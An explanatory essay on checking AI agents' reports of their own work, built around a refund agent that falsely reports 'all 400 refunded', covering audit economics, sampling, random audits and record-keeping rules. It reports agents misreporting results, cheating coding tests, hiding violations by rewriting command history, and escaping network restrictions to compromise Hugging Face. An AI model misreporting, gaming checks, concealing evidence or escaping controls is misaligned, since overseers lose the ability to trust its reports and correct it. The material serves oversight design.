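Keeping both versions lets an auditor see what information the second agent had when it acted. If somebody overwrote "all 400 refunded" with the correct figures, the closed tickets would look like the second agent's mistake. The shop would also lose the evidence it needs to measure how often its agents' reports are wrong. The overselling rubric also counts a false claim even if the agent corrects it later. A visible correction also helps the next agent. In the experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, successors did better with a note that described the mistake than with a history edited to hide it.

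If other people and agents have copied the original report, their copies need correcting too. The note "Refund issued" is still on 28 customers' accounts, and "400 refunds" is in the manager's monthly summary. Unless somebody finds and corrects these copies, the next support agent will again tell a customer that her money is on its way. The lost connection may also have affected other runs that night, so their reports need checking even if nobody has complained.

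An unsupported claim needs different treatment, because nobody has shown that it is false. In the longer report, the shop could ask the email provider for its delivery log. Until the log arrives, the claim can go to the next agent marked "not verified", with an instruction not to tell customers that they have already received an email.

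## Deciding how much to check

Checking an agent's work can cost as much as the agent saves. If a clerk has to look up each of the 400 refunds, the shop might as well have paid the clerk to issue them. Discussing human oversight more broadly, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that it can be expensive and can defeat the purpose of agents, which is to work by themselves. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) felt that following an agent too closely made a person "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

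The problem may get worse. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes an economic model in which the cost of automation falls sharply while the cost of human verification barely changes. The model's lead author, Catalini (2026), also expects fewer expert reviewers as the junior jobs where people gain experience disappear.

This is a strong case against having people check everything. But some checks need no human time, and some false reports do far more harm than others.

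### What a check is worth

Let *f* be the share of reports that are false, *d* the share of false reports that a check catches, *L* the loss from an undetected false report, and *c* the cost of a check. Without checks, the average loss per report is *fL*. With them, it is *f*(1 − *d*)*L* plus the cost *c*. A check therefore pays for itself when

*f* · *d* · *L* > *c*

Suppose the refund agent reports on each customer separately, and a false "refund issued" costs the shop $50 in support time and bank fees. If 7% of reports are false, as in Advani's customer-service data, and a check catches 80% of them, the check is worth up to

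0.07 × 0.8 × $50 = $2.80

That buys less than six minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour.

The result depends heavily on *f*. The same check is worth 16 cents at the telecom tasks' rate of 0.4%, and about $25 at the 63% calculated for long file reviews. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners' oversight varied with risk, task complexity, trust and time pressure. Risk affects *L*, and complexity affects *f*. Trust is a good guide only if it matches the measured *f*. Time pressure raises the cost of a check but doesn't reduce the harm from a false report.

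The 80% is plausible for a good automatic check. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested software that looks for broken rules in agents' logs. The software detected violations in 79.8% of the runs that contained them, once the researchers had made the agents produce structured records of users' permissions and security-related actions. Because the software looked for broken rules rather than false reports, a team still has to measure its own *d*.

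Reviewers may catch fewer errors than they expect. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes research in which managers reviewed an AI system's work less carefully when they thought of it as a coworker. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* adds that keeping reviewers alert costs more as errors become rarer. Better reports therefore weaken the case for human review, because reviewers have fewer errors to find and finding them costs more.

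*L* should include only losses that the check can still prevent. Insurance can shift some of the loss to someone else. Under the scheme in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, the agent's provider sets money aside and pays a user whose agent broke a promised rule. But the user has to detect the violation first, so checking is still necessary.

### A query, a clerk and an investigation

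The table shows how large the loss must be to justify each of four checks if *f* is 7% and *d* is 80% for all of them. The first three costs are invented.

| Check | Cost | Loss above which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic query of the payment ledger | $0.01 | $0.18 |
| Ten minutes of a clerk's time | $5 | $89 |
| An hour of a specialist's time | $120 | $2,143 |
| AI analysis of one very long transcript | About $308 | About $5,500 |

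For a $50 loss, running the query is clearly worthwhile, but having a clerk check is not. A query can also catch more than 80% of the faults it was written for. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a hypothetical audit in which a fixed matching rule always catches a duplicate invoice, while a model detects hidden instructions in a supplier's note only with some probability.

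The last row comes from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence, which included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The $308 is the total divided by the number of transcripts. It overstates the cost of reading each one, because the total also covered 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. An ordinary refund transcript would cost far less to read.

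An irreversible action can justify a much more expensive check. Suppose an agent reports that it has confirmed a supplier's new bank details, and a false report would send $5,000 to a fraudster. A check that catches 80% of false reports saves an average of $280 per report if 7% of reports are false, and $16 if 0.4% are. Ten minutes of a clerk's time is worth paying for in both cases, provided the clerk checks before the money is sent.

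It is often cheaper to use software to select which reports a person checks. The detector in the earlier example flagged 135 of 1,000 reports, including 42 of the 70 false ones. Suppose a clerk catches 80% of the false reports they examine, each check costs $5, and each false report caught saves $50.

| | Clerk checks all 1,000 | Clerk checks the 135 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the clerk's time | $5,000 | $675 |
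| False reports caught | 56 | About 34 |
| Loss prevented | $2,800 | About $1,680 |
| Net result | $2,200 worse off | About $1,000 better off |

The clerk still spends $465 of the $675 checking reports that are true. If the clerk had time to check only 60 flags, in no particular order, they would catch about 15 false reports. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) similarly concludes that when regulators have too few people to review what the software flags, false alarms matter as much as detection.

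### When the report alone is enough

Relying on the report is reasonable if the reader will see the result anyway. Someone who asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer will read the draft before sending it, so a false "I kept it under 100 words" does little harm. This applies only to the part of the result that the reader sees. A developer who opens a new web page can see that it loads, but not whether the agent ran the tests.

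Accepting an agent's report without checking it is also reasonable if the step is easy to undo and somebody will notice in time that it went wrong. An agent that sorts a folder of photographs can put them back. A closed ticket is just as easy to reopen, but an unpaid customer may wait weeks before anyone does, so being able to reopen it doesn't help much.

Finally, an error in the report sometimes does little harm. If an agent summarises ten articles to help someone choose which to read, an error wastes a few minutes. But somebody may later use the report for something more important, as happened when the manager's "400 refunds" became evidence that the workflow was reliable.

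### Where to put the checks

The first priority is to check irreversible steps before the agent takes them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that human review is not a meaningful control if the reviewer gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change. Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells AI governance software, describes a case in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Security monitoring flagged the agent's network traffic, but only after the agent had started acting outside its task.

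In the refund run, the payment is the hardest step to reverse. The gateway could look for an existing refund before it passes on each payment request. This would have stopped the three duplicates if the first payments had already reached the ledger. A limit on each refund, such as $200, would also cap the loss from any single payment, so less would depend on the check.

Handoffs that many later steps depend on come next. The second agent's 400 closed tickets, the notes on customers' accounts and the manager's summary all depend on the parent agent's one line. If the line is false, the shop loses $50 for each of 28 customers, or $1,400. At the same values of *f* and *d*, checking the line is worth about $78, and the ledger query costs far less.

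Waiting until the end of a chain also makes the check harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no single log holds the reasoning behind a decision made across several agents, so a reviewer has to piece it together. A check at the handoff needs only the request list and the ledger.

A reviewer checking one agent's work can concentrate on the choices that matter most. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tries to identify which of a coding agent's decisions a user should verify. Its test cases include requirements the agent omitted and substitutions that changed what the code did.

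The shop can check a sample of the remaining work afterwards. After fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Data & Society (2026) concluded that people need to set limits before an agent starts, monitor it while it works and audit it afterwards, and that each practice has its own limitations. An audit can't prevent the loss it finds, but it can show whether the shop should keep using the agent in the same way.

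### How many to sample

If a share *r* of reports is false, the chance that *n* randomly chosen reports are all true is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one false report, this chance has to be no more than 5%, which gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Share of reports that are false | Reports to check |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

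These numbers are correct only if the check always recognises a false report. If it catches only 80% of them, *r* has to be multiplied by 0.8, and the 59 becomes 74. Even with a perfect check, a clean sample doesn't show that there are no false reports. 59 true reports in a row support the conclusion that fewer than 5% are false, and 299 in a row support fewer than 1%.

The same formula works for requests within one report. In the refund run, 28 of the 400 requests, or 7%, went unpaid, so a random sample of 42 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The ledger doesn't need sampling, because a query can cover all 400 requests. Sampling is useful for checking what the ledger doesn't show, such as whether the money reached the customer's bank, because somebody has to ask each customer.

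If only four of the 400 payments had failed to arrive, the formula would give a sample size of 299. The formula assumes a very large pool, so this is more than necessary. For a batch of 400, a sample of 211 would be enough, but that is still over half the customers.

A sample of 42 requests would contain about three unpaid ones. The shop would learn that the run had gone wrong, but to find the other 25 unpaid customers, it would have to check every request.

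If a shop checks 59 of its AI agents' October reports and finds them all true, it has good evidence about that month's reports as a group, but any report nobody checked could still be false. The result also goes out of date when the shop changes the model or gives it harder work.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, serious faults. Holistic AI reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a reviewer would need a random sample of about 141,000 runs to be 95% sure of seeing at least one.

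An imperfect AI reviewer can still help estimate how common a fault is. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of the clean transcripts, the strongest caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on tests and about 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities. Hall and Thompson consider such auditors extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not good enough when catching nearly every case is very important.

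If a reviewer flags a share *s* of reports, catches a share *d* of the false ones and wrongly flags a share *w* of the true ones, the estimated share of false reports is

*r* = (*s* − *w*) / (*d* − *w*)

For example, if a check flags 80% of false reports (*d*) and 5% of accurate ones (*w*), and it flags 9% of reports overall, then about 5.3% of all reports are false. The team can make this estimate without knowing which flags are right, but it needs values of *d* and *w* measured on similar work.

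Ordinary software, not the agents, should choose which reports to check. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) gave agents one customer request each and told them to send about 1% or 0.5% of requests to human review, at random and regardless of content. As the title indicates, shared or structured inputs made the agents' combined choices less random. A random number generator outside the agents avoids this problem. If it chooses after an agent has finished, the agent also can't know while working whether anyone will check its report.

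### Whether random audits discourage misconduct

Checks can catch false reports, and if agents respond to incentives, the prospect of a check might also prevent some. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that weigh the possible gain from a persuasive but incorrect answer against the chance of detection and the size of the penalty.

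*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) adds the possibility that the agent hides the evidence. In its economic model, an agent chooses whether to take an authorised or an unauthorised action, and how much effort to put into concealing an unauthorised one, for example by rewriting its command history. The provider decides how often to audit and how heavily to penalise violations in the agent's training. The agent knows the odds of being caught and chooses whatever gives it the best expected score.

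More auditing can then have opposite effects on different agents. In an invented example, an agent loses 100 points if an audit finds a violation, but it can give up 2 points to conceal the violation well enough that an audit finds it only one time in ten.

| Gain from the violation | 1% of runs audited | 5% of runs audited |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Violates openly; caught 1% of the time | Does not violate |
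| 50 points | Violates openly; caught 1% of the time | Violates and conceals it; caught 0.5% of the time |

At a 1% audit rate, the expected penalty for an open violation is only 1 point, so concealing it isn't worth 2 points. At 5%, the expected penalty is 5 points. The agent with little to gain stops committing violations, and the other starts hiding them. The shop would be auditing five times as often but catching the agent that hides its violations half as often. A fall in violations found would therefore not show that agents were behaving better.

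A larger penalty can make rare audits sufficient. Let *g* be the agent's gain, *k* the cost of concealment, *q* the chance that an audit finds the concealed violation, and *S* the penalty. The share of runs to audit must then be at least

(*g* − *k*) / (*q* · *S*)

for whichever way of concealing the violation makes this number largest, including not concealing it at all. For the agent with 50 points to gain, a penalty of 100 gives 480%, so even auditing every run would not deter it. With a penalty of 10,000, auditing 4.8% of runs is enough. But if the agent can erase the evidence completely for 2 points, *q* is zero, and no penalty or number of audits will work.

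Gans and Holden show that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model under three conditions:

- The evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it.
- The agent can't learn before it acts whether it will be audited.
- The penalty can be larger than the loss of the reward for the task.

If the agent can use resources to learn about which work will be selected for audit, raising the penalty can't lower the required audit rate below a certain minimum. If the agent can easily erase the evidence, the provider has to make violations less rewarding or concealment harder. One way to make violations relatively less rewarding is to give the agent some credit for stopping when it can't do a task properly.

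Gans and Holden use the Hugging Face incident as an example. The agents earned credit only for a correct answer, and most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would only take away that credit, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse for them than stopping. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' observed attempts to alter it, so Gans and Holden blame the small penalty and a grader fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to find out how it worked.

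The case for deterring agents with audits is theoretical, and one experiment gives little support for relying on it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents coding tests they could pass by breaking the specification. Threatening a review deterred only one of the main models, but a sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. In the experiment, 22% of the reports described rule-breaking code as compliant.

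A shop that rents its model can't set the penalties used in training, but it can deny the agent access to the ledger, wait until the run has finished to choose which requests to audit, and accept "372 refunded, 28 not done" as a valid result. Audits will probably help more by catching false reports than by preventing them, because the threat of an audit won't change the report of an agent that doesn't know it skipped 28 requests.

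## What laws, auditors and company policies require

The refund shop can mostly decide how much of its agents' work to record and check. A securities broker, a drug maker or an employer that uses an agent to rank job applicants has less choice, because the law may require it to keep certain records for a set period. Organisations can choose whether to follow a voluntary standard, unless a contract with a customer requires it.

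An organisation that uses an agent still has these duties. *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026) reports that four national regulators consider organisations responsible for how they use agents and for complying with existing rules. The shop still owes 28 customers their money, whatever its agent reported. But most of the existing rules predate agents, so working out what they require of an agent takes some interpretation.

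### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which fall into two groups. One, in Annex III, covers uses such as recruitment, managing workers, credit checks, education and the pricing of life and health insurance. The other covers products such as medical devices and lifts, and their safety components. The duties therefore probably cover an agent that shortlists job applicants but not one that issues refunds.

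Article 12 requires the system itself to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for a hiring agent, so the agent's provider has to work out which events to record.

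Two other articles require organisations to keep the logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* covers providers, the companies that develop a system or put it into service under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use it. Providers and deployers must both keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. A company that builds a hiring agent on a rented model for its own use could be both provider and deployer.

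A vendor and an employer that rents its agent each have to keep only the logs under their control. If only the vendor holds the log, Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not require the employer to keep a copy. An employer that may later need to explain why the agent rejected an applicant should therefore secure access to the log in its contract.

An agent's closing report would almost certainly not count as a log under Article 12, because it is written at the end and does not record events as they happen. None of these logging provisions specifies who may write to the log or change it, so an agent with permission to edit its own log would not breach their wording. The Act's other requirements for high-risk systems might still rule this out.

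None of the three duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the start to 2 December 2027. The date for products and their safety components is now 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

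A high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the relevant date has to comply with these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so some systems may never have to. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hiring agent that a private employer installs in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from the logging duties for years. But companies often replace the model inside an agent, and someone will have to decide whether that counts as a significant change.

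### US records of drugs and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter rule on who writes the record. It applies to companies that keep electronic records under FDA regulations, such as drug and device makers. Paragraph (e) of the rule, 21 CFR 11.10 (eCFR, *Controls for closed systems*), requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail that independently records when operators create, change or delete records. Changes must not hide earlier information. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record it covers and let the FDA inspect it.

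An agent's report isn't independent of the agent whose actions it describes, though it may meet other parts of this description, since a computer generates it and can timestamp it. The rule also requires companies to limit access to authorised people, and that would be hard to reconcile with letting an agent rewrite the trail.

The word "operator" raises another problem when an agent enters data through an employee's account, because the audit trail will attribute the entries to the employee. Companies must also have written policies that hold people responsible for actions under their electronic signatures. Giving each agent its own account would separate its entries from those of the employee who supervises it.

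An audit trail of this kind shows how a record changed, but not whether the original entry was true. Suppose a laboratory agent enters "sample 12 passed" without running the test. The trail will correctly show the time of the entry and the account that made it. Other paragraphs of the rule are more relevant to this fault. They require companies, where appropriate, to use checks that enforce the permitted order of steps and checks on whether data come from a valid source. Software that refused to accept "passed" until the instrument had sent a reading would stop this false entry.

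The FDA does not always enforce some of the rule's provisions on validation, audit trails, retention and copying, according to *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a guide from the software vendor IntuitionLabs. This enforcement discretion doesn't cover the underlying drug and device regulations that require the records.

### US brokers and dealers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers and dealers to make and preserve certain business records. Its Rule 17a-4, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (eCFR), requires them to keep some records for six years and many others, including business communications and internal memos, for three. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years.

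A firm that keeps these records electronically can either use storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, or allow changes but keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion so that it can re-create the original. The trail must include the identity of the individual who made a change "if applicable". That wording doesn't clearly cover an agent, so a firm would be wise to record the agent's identity too.

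Both methods can accurately preserve a false statement. Suppose an agent reports "all 60 trades booked" when the firm's daily record holds only 58, and the firm files the report as an internal memo. The rule requires the storage system to verify automatically that its processes for storing and retaining records are complete and accurate. FINRA (2022) says this is meant to ensure that the system captures all of an original record without errors. The memo would pass this check because the stored copy matches what the agent wrote. It still couldn't replace the daily record of trades, which the firm has to make separately.

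The audit trail may also begin too late to show how an error arose. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the audit-trail requirement covers the daily record of purchases and sales, but not each change to the information during the day. If an agent entered a trade wrongly at 10 a.m. and corrected it at noon, the firm might have no record of the mistake. To know how often its agents make errors, a firm has to log more than the rule requires.

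FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, has issued guidance on agents but has not created a new duty to log what they do. Its *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that reasoning over many steps can make an agent's results hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, and where to involve a person. For generative AI in general, it suggests storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used, and having people regularly review outputs for errors.

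These are suggestions, but FINRA's Rule 3110 is binding and requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. A firm that let an agent book trades and never checked the agent's reports might find it hard to show that its system meets this standard. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a conference in October 2026 that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI". IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that he also wants accountable people in each firm to look at the results of AI processes.

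### Auditors and SOC 2

Auditors come closest to having a general duty to check a report. Under AS 1105, the US standard on audit evidence, an auditor who wants to rely on information the audited company produced must first test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough. An agent's report of "All 400 refunded" would fail on accuracy, completeness and level of detail.

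The auditor has this duty, not the shop, and only when using the information as evidence. An annual audit also looks for errors large enough to matter in the company's accounts. If each of the 28 missing refunds was for $42, the total is $1,176, which a large retailer's auditor would have no particular reason to look for. The audit gives the shop a good method to copy, but it can't replace the shop's own check.

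SOC 2 is usually a contractual requirement. A company that provides a service, such as hosting agents, hires an independent accountant to examine its controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Its customers ask for the report before they sign. Every SOC 2 examination covers security, but the company can leave out processing integrity, a separate category that covers whether the system processes work completely and accurately.

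A vendor's SOC 2 report may show that its systems are hard for intruders to reach, but not that anyone tested whether its agents finish their jobs. A customer should check which categories the report covers and whether it includes the agent product. The customer should also ask for a Type 2 report, which covers how the controls worked over a period, rather than a Type 1 report, which covers their design on a single date.

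### Voluntary standards and frameworks

*NIST SP 800-53*, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the clearest rule against letting an agent edit its own log. US federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their systems, and other organisations can adopt it by choice or accept it in a contract. Control AU-9 requires an organisation to protect its audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion. An optional addition lets only a small group of privileged users manage logging, because a person being audited might otherwise alter the evidence. The same reasoning applies to a refund agent with administrator rights.

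Control AC-5, on separation of duties, means dividing work so that nobody can both misuse a system and hide the misuse. In the shop, neither the account that issues refunds nor the account that closes tickets should have any control over the log. The catalogue also requires somebody to review audit records for unusual activity, at intervals the organisation sets. In early 2026, NIST began work on standards specifically for agents, including a project on how agents identify themselves and show what they are allowed to do.

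Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It asks organisations to limit an agent's powers before using it, to make people meaningfully accountable for it, and to test and monitor it. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, which for the shop might mean any refund over $200.

ISO/IEC 24970, the standard on AI system logging, will also be voluntary. Providers of high-risk systems in Europe may rely more on the European standard, prEN 18229-1, because the EU intends its own standards to provide technical ways to meet the Act's requirements. The EU cited late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

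### Whether any rule requires a comparison

| Rule | Whom it binds | Record it demands | Protection from change | Kept for | Would an agent's report be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs of events | None specified in these provisions | At least six months | Almost certainly not |
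| 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Companies that keep electronic records under FDA rules | Independent, time-stamped trail of entries and changes | Changes must not hide earlier information | As long as the record it covers | No |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers and dealers | Required business records | Storage nobody can rewrite, or a trail that allows the original to be re-created | Often three or six years | No, though the firm may have to keep the report too |
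| AS 1105 | Auditors of US public companies | Evidence that company information is accurate and complete | The auditor may test the company's controls | Seven years, under a related standard | No |
| *NIST SP 800-53* | US federal agencies, and others by choice or contract | Audit records of system events | No unauthorised access, change or deletion | A period the organisation sets | No |
| SOC 2 | Service companies that agree to an examination | Evidence that their controls work | Depends on the controls examined | Depends on the company and its contracts | No |

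None of these rules would allow an agent's report to replace the required record. But having to keep a separate record doesn't mean anyone has to compare the report with it. A company could keep six months of perfect logs under the AI Act while relying on unchecked reports for every decision in its workflow.

The AI Act might still indirectly lead deployers to compare an agent's reports with its log. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and to monitor the system on the basis of those instructions. If the instructions for a hiring agent require a weekly comparison, an employer that skips it risks breaching the Act. Without such an instruction, the duty to monitor is much vaguer. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 12 and 26, among others, and could use them to explain what adequate monitoring involves.

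The Act also makes it risky to pass a false report to a regulator. The Digital Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain systems, including many in which the same company developed both the model and the system built on it. Such a company can be fined if it answers the office's request for information with an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. It therefore has a strong reason to check an agent's summary before copying it into a reply. This protects the regulator from false reports, but not the next agent in the company's workflow.

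Katten's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) reports that SEC examiners plan to assess whether firms' statements about AI are accurate and whether firms' operations and controls match what they have told investors. If a firm advertises that a person reviews every trade its agent makes, examiners may ask for evidence, but they will not be testing the agent's own reports of its work.

AS 1105 requires an auditor who relies on a company's own information to test either that information or the company's controls over it. The FDA's checks on the order of steps and the source of data can block some false entries, and the AI Act calls for people to verify biometric matches. But for an ordinary handoff between two agents, none of these rules clearly requires anyone to open the log, so whether anyone does depends on the organisation's own policy.

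### Policies inside an organisation

In *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues recommend that a company's policy start with the controls it already uses for employees. They adjust these controls for agents, whose access may let them do things they have no authority to do. An employee with a key to the stockroom knows not to take things home, but an agent may treat any action its credentials permit as acceptable. Written instructions therefore need to be backed by technical limits, such as restricted permissions and approval gates.

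For the refund agent, a short policy might look like this:

| Rule | What it means for refunds | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has a named owner | The support manager answers for the refund agent, and a named deputy covers absences | Ask who can stop tonight's run, then call that person |
| No agent can edit its own log | The gateway writes the log, and the agent's account has no access to it | Try to delete a test entry with the agent's credentials |
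| A task closes only with evidence | The ticket system requires a matching ledger entry before it closes a ticket | Submit a false "refunded" report for a test request |
| Somebody checks a sample | Each month, a clerk asks a random sample of customers whether the money arrived | Include a known failure and see whether the clerk finds it |
| Logs outlast possible disputes | The shop keeps refund entries until customers can no longer contest them | Retrieve one entry from the oldest month |
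| A false report leads to a review | The owner finds the cause and checks other runs that may share it | Look for a finding and a change after the last incident |

A job title isn't enough to satisfy the first rule. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has found that teams often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It wants evidence of a named reviewer, the decisions that person can make, what should prompt them to intervene, whom they turn to next, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. If the refund agent reports that "a few calls timed out", someone should already know whether to stop the second agent from closing tickets.

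The rule on closing tasks probably helps the most, because it means tasks can't be closed on the agent's report alone. If the ticket system checks for a ledger entry, the 28 unpaid tickets stay open even when the agent reports "all 400 refunded". The rule needs an exception for tasks that leave no such evidence, such as a telephone call to a customer. For these, the system can mark the result as unverified and let the owner decide.

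The FDA's principle of keeping an audit trail at least as long as the record it covers is a better guide to retention than a fixed minimum. Suppose customers could dispute a refund for a year, but the shop kept logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum. It would delete its log of the 3 November run in early May and have no log to show a customer who complained in June. Privacy law may still require the shop to delete customers' messages sooner.

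An incident review should lead to a change in the agent or its surroundings. Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest restricting the agent's permissions, reconfiguring or retraining it, suspending it, or taking it out of service. They also recommend periodic tests under realistic and hostile conditions to check whether an agent stays within its limits and defers to human approval. After the refund run, the shop could simulate a lost connection and see whether the parent agent still reports complete success.

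Meeting some of these rules depends on the vendor. FINRA recommends that firms review the default settings of vendors' tools and adjust them to fit the firm's needs and legal duties. Several agent products leave out the inputs and results of tool calls unless the customer changes the settings. FINRA also recommends procedures for returning or destroying a firm's data when a contract ends. The shop should insist that the vendor return agents' logs, because destroying them could remove the only record of a disputed payment.

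The law firm Dechert (2026) expects SEC examiners to look closely at what firms actually do, and not to accept policies that firms haven't implemented, monitored and tested. The shop can use the last column of the table to check whether its policies are being followed before an examiner does.

### The case against heavy rules

The most common objection to these requirements is their cost. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and calls the recent changes "more cosmetic than real". The EU partly agrees, acknowledging in the Digital Omnibus that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

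Compliance burdens small firms most because much of its cost doesn't depend on how much they use an agent. If writing procedures, training a reviewer and preparing for inspections take 40 hours a year at $30 an hour, the annual cost is $1,200. That is $3 per refund for a shop that handles 400 refunds a year, but less than one cent per refund for one that handles 400 a night.

Smaller firms usually get lighter duties. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that companies with fewer than 750 employees, within certain financial limits, now qualify for simpler documentation, adapted quality management and lower maximum fines. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes a looser approach. Dechert reports that the FCA's new AI guidance uses examples of good and poor practice instead of detailed requirements, and that the FCA's expectations vary with a firm's size and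 activities.

Under either approach, storing the refund log and querying the ledger cost very little. Proving to somebody else that the controls exist is the expensive part. It is reasonable to excuse a small shop from much of that paperwork, but its customers who don't receive their refunds lose as much as a large retailer's would.

Another objection is that logs of agents also record the people who work with them. An entry may show who gave the agent its instructions, what they typed and how long they took to approve a payment. A manager could use these details to rank employees, although the shop collected them to check refunds.

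The AI Act offers employees some protection. Annex III lists systems for monitoring workers and evaluating their performance as high-risk, so using AI to rank staff from agents' logs could be a high-risk use. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. These duties don't apply yet, and they wouldn't stop a manager from reading an ordinary log. A company can reduce the risk by recording the agent's actions in detail and its employees' actions only where they gave an instruction or approval. It can also store employees' names separately and forbid using the log for performance reviews.

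If a company removes every name from the log, nobody can find out who approved a $5,000 payment, and the approval becomes a much weaker control. Staff who know what the log contains, who can read it and when the company will delete it can at least hold their employer to those terms.

The objection that nobody reads the logs is harder to answer, because a company can meet a duty to keep logs without anyone reading them. Unread logs do have some value. If a customer complains after four months, the shop can still discover from the log that her refund request timed out, and then find the other 27, but the log won't have helped her before then.

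Requiring companies to keep more logs, or to keep them longer, wouldn't help with this, but a narrower rule might. It could require a comparison only before an agent's report triggers a payment, the closing of a complaint or another step that is hard to reverse. Companies could still treat the comparison as a formality, so an inspector should ask about the procedure and also how many reports the company checked last month, how many were false, and what it changed.
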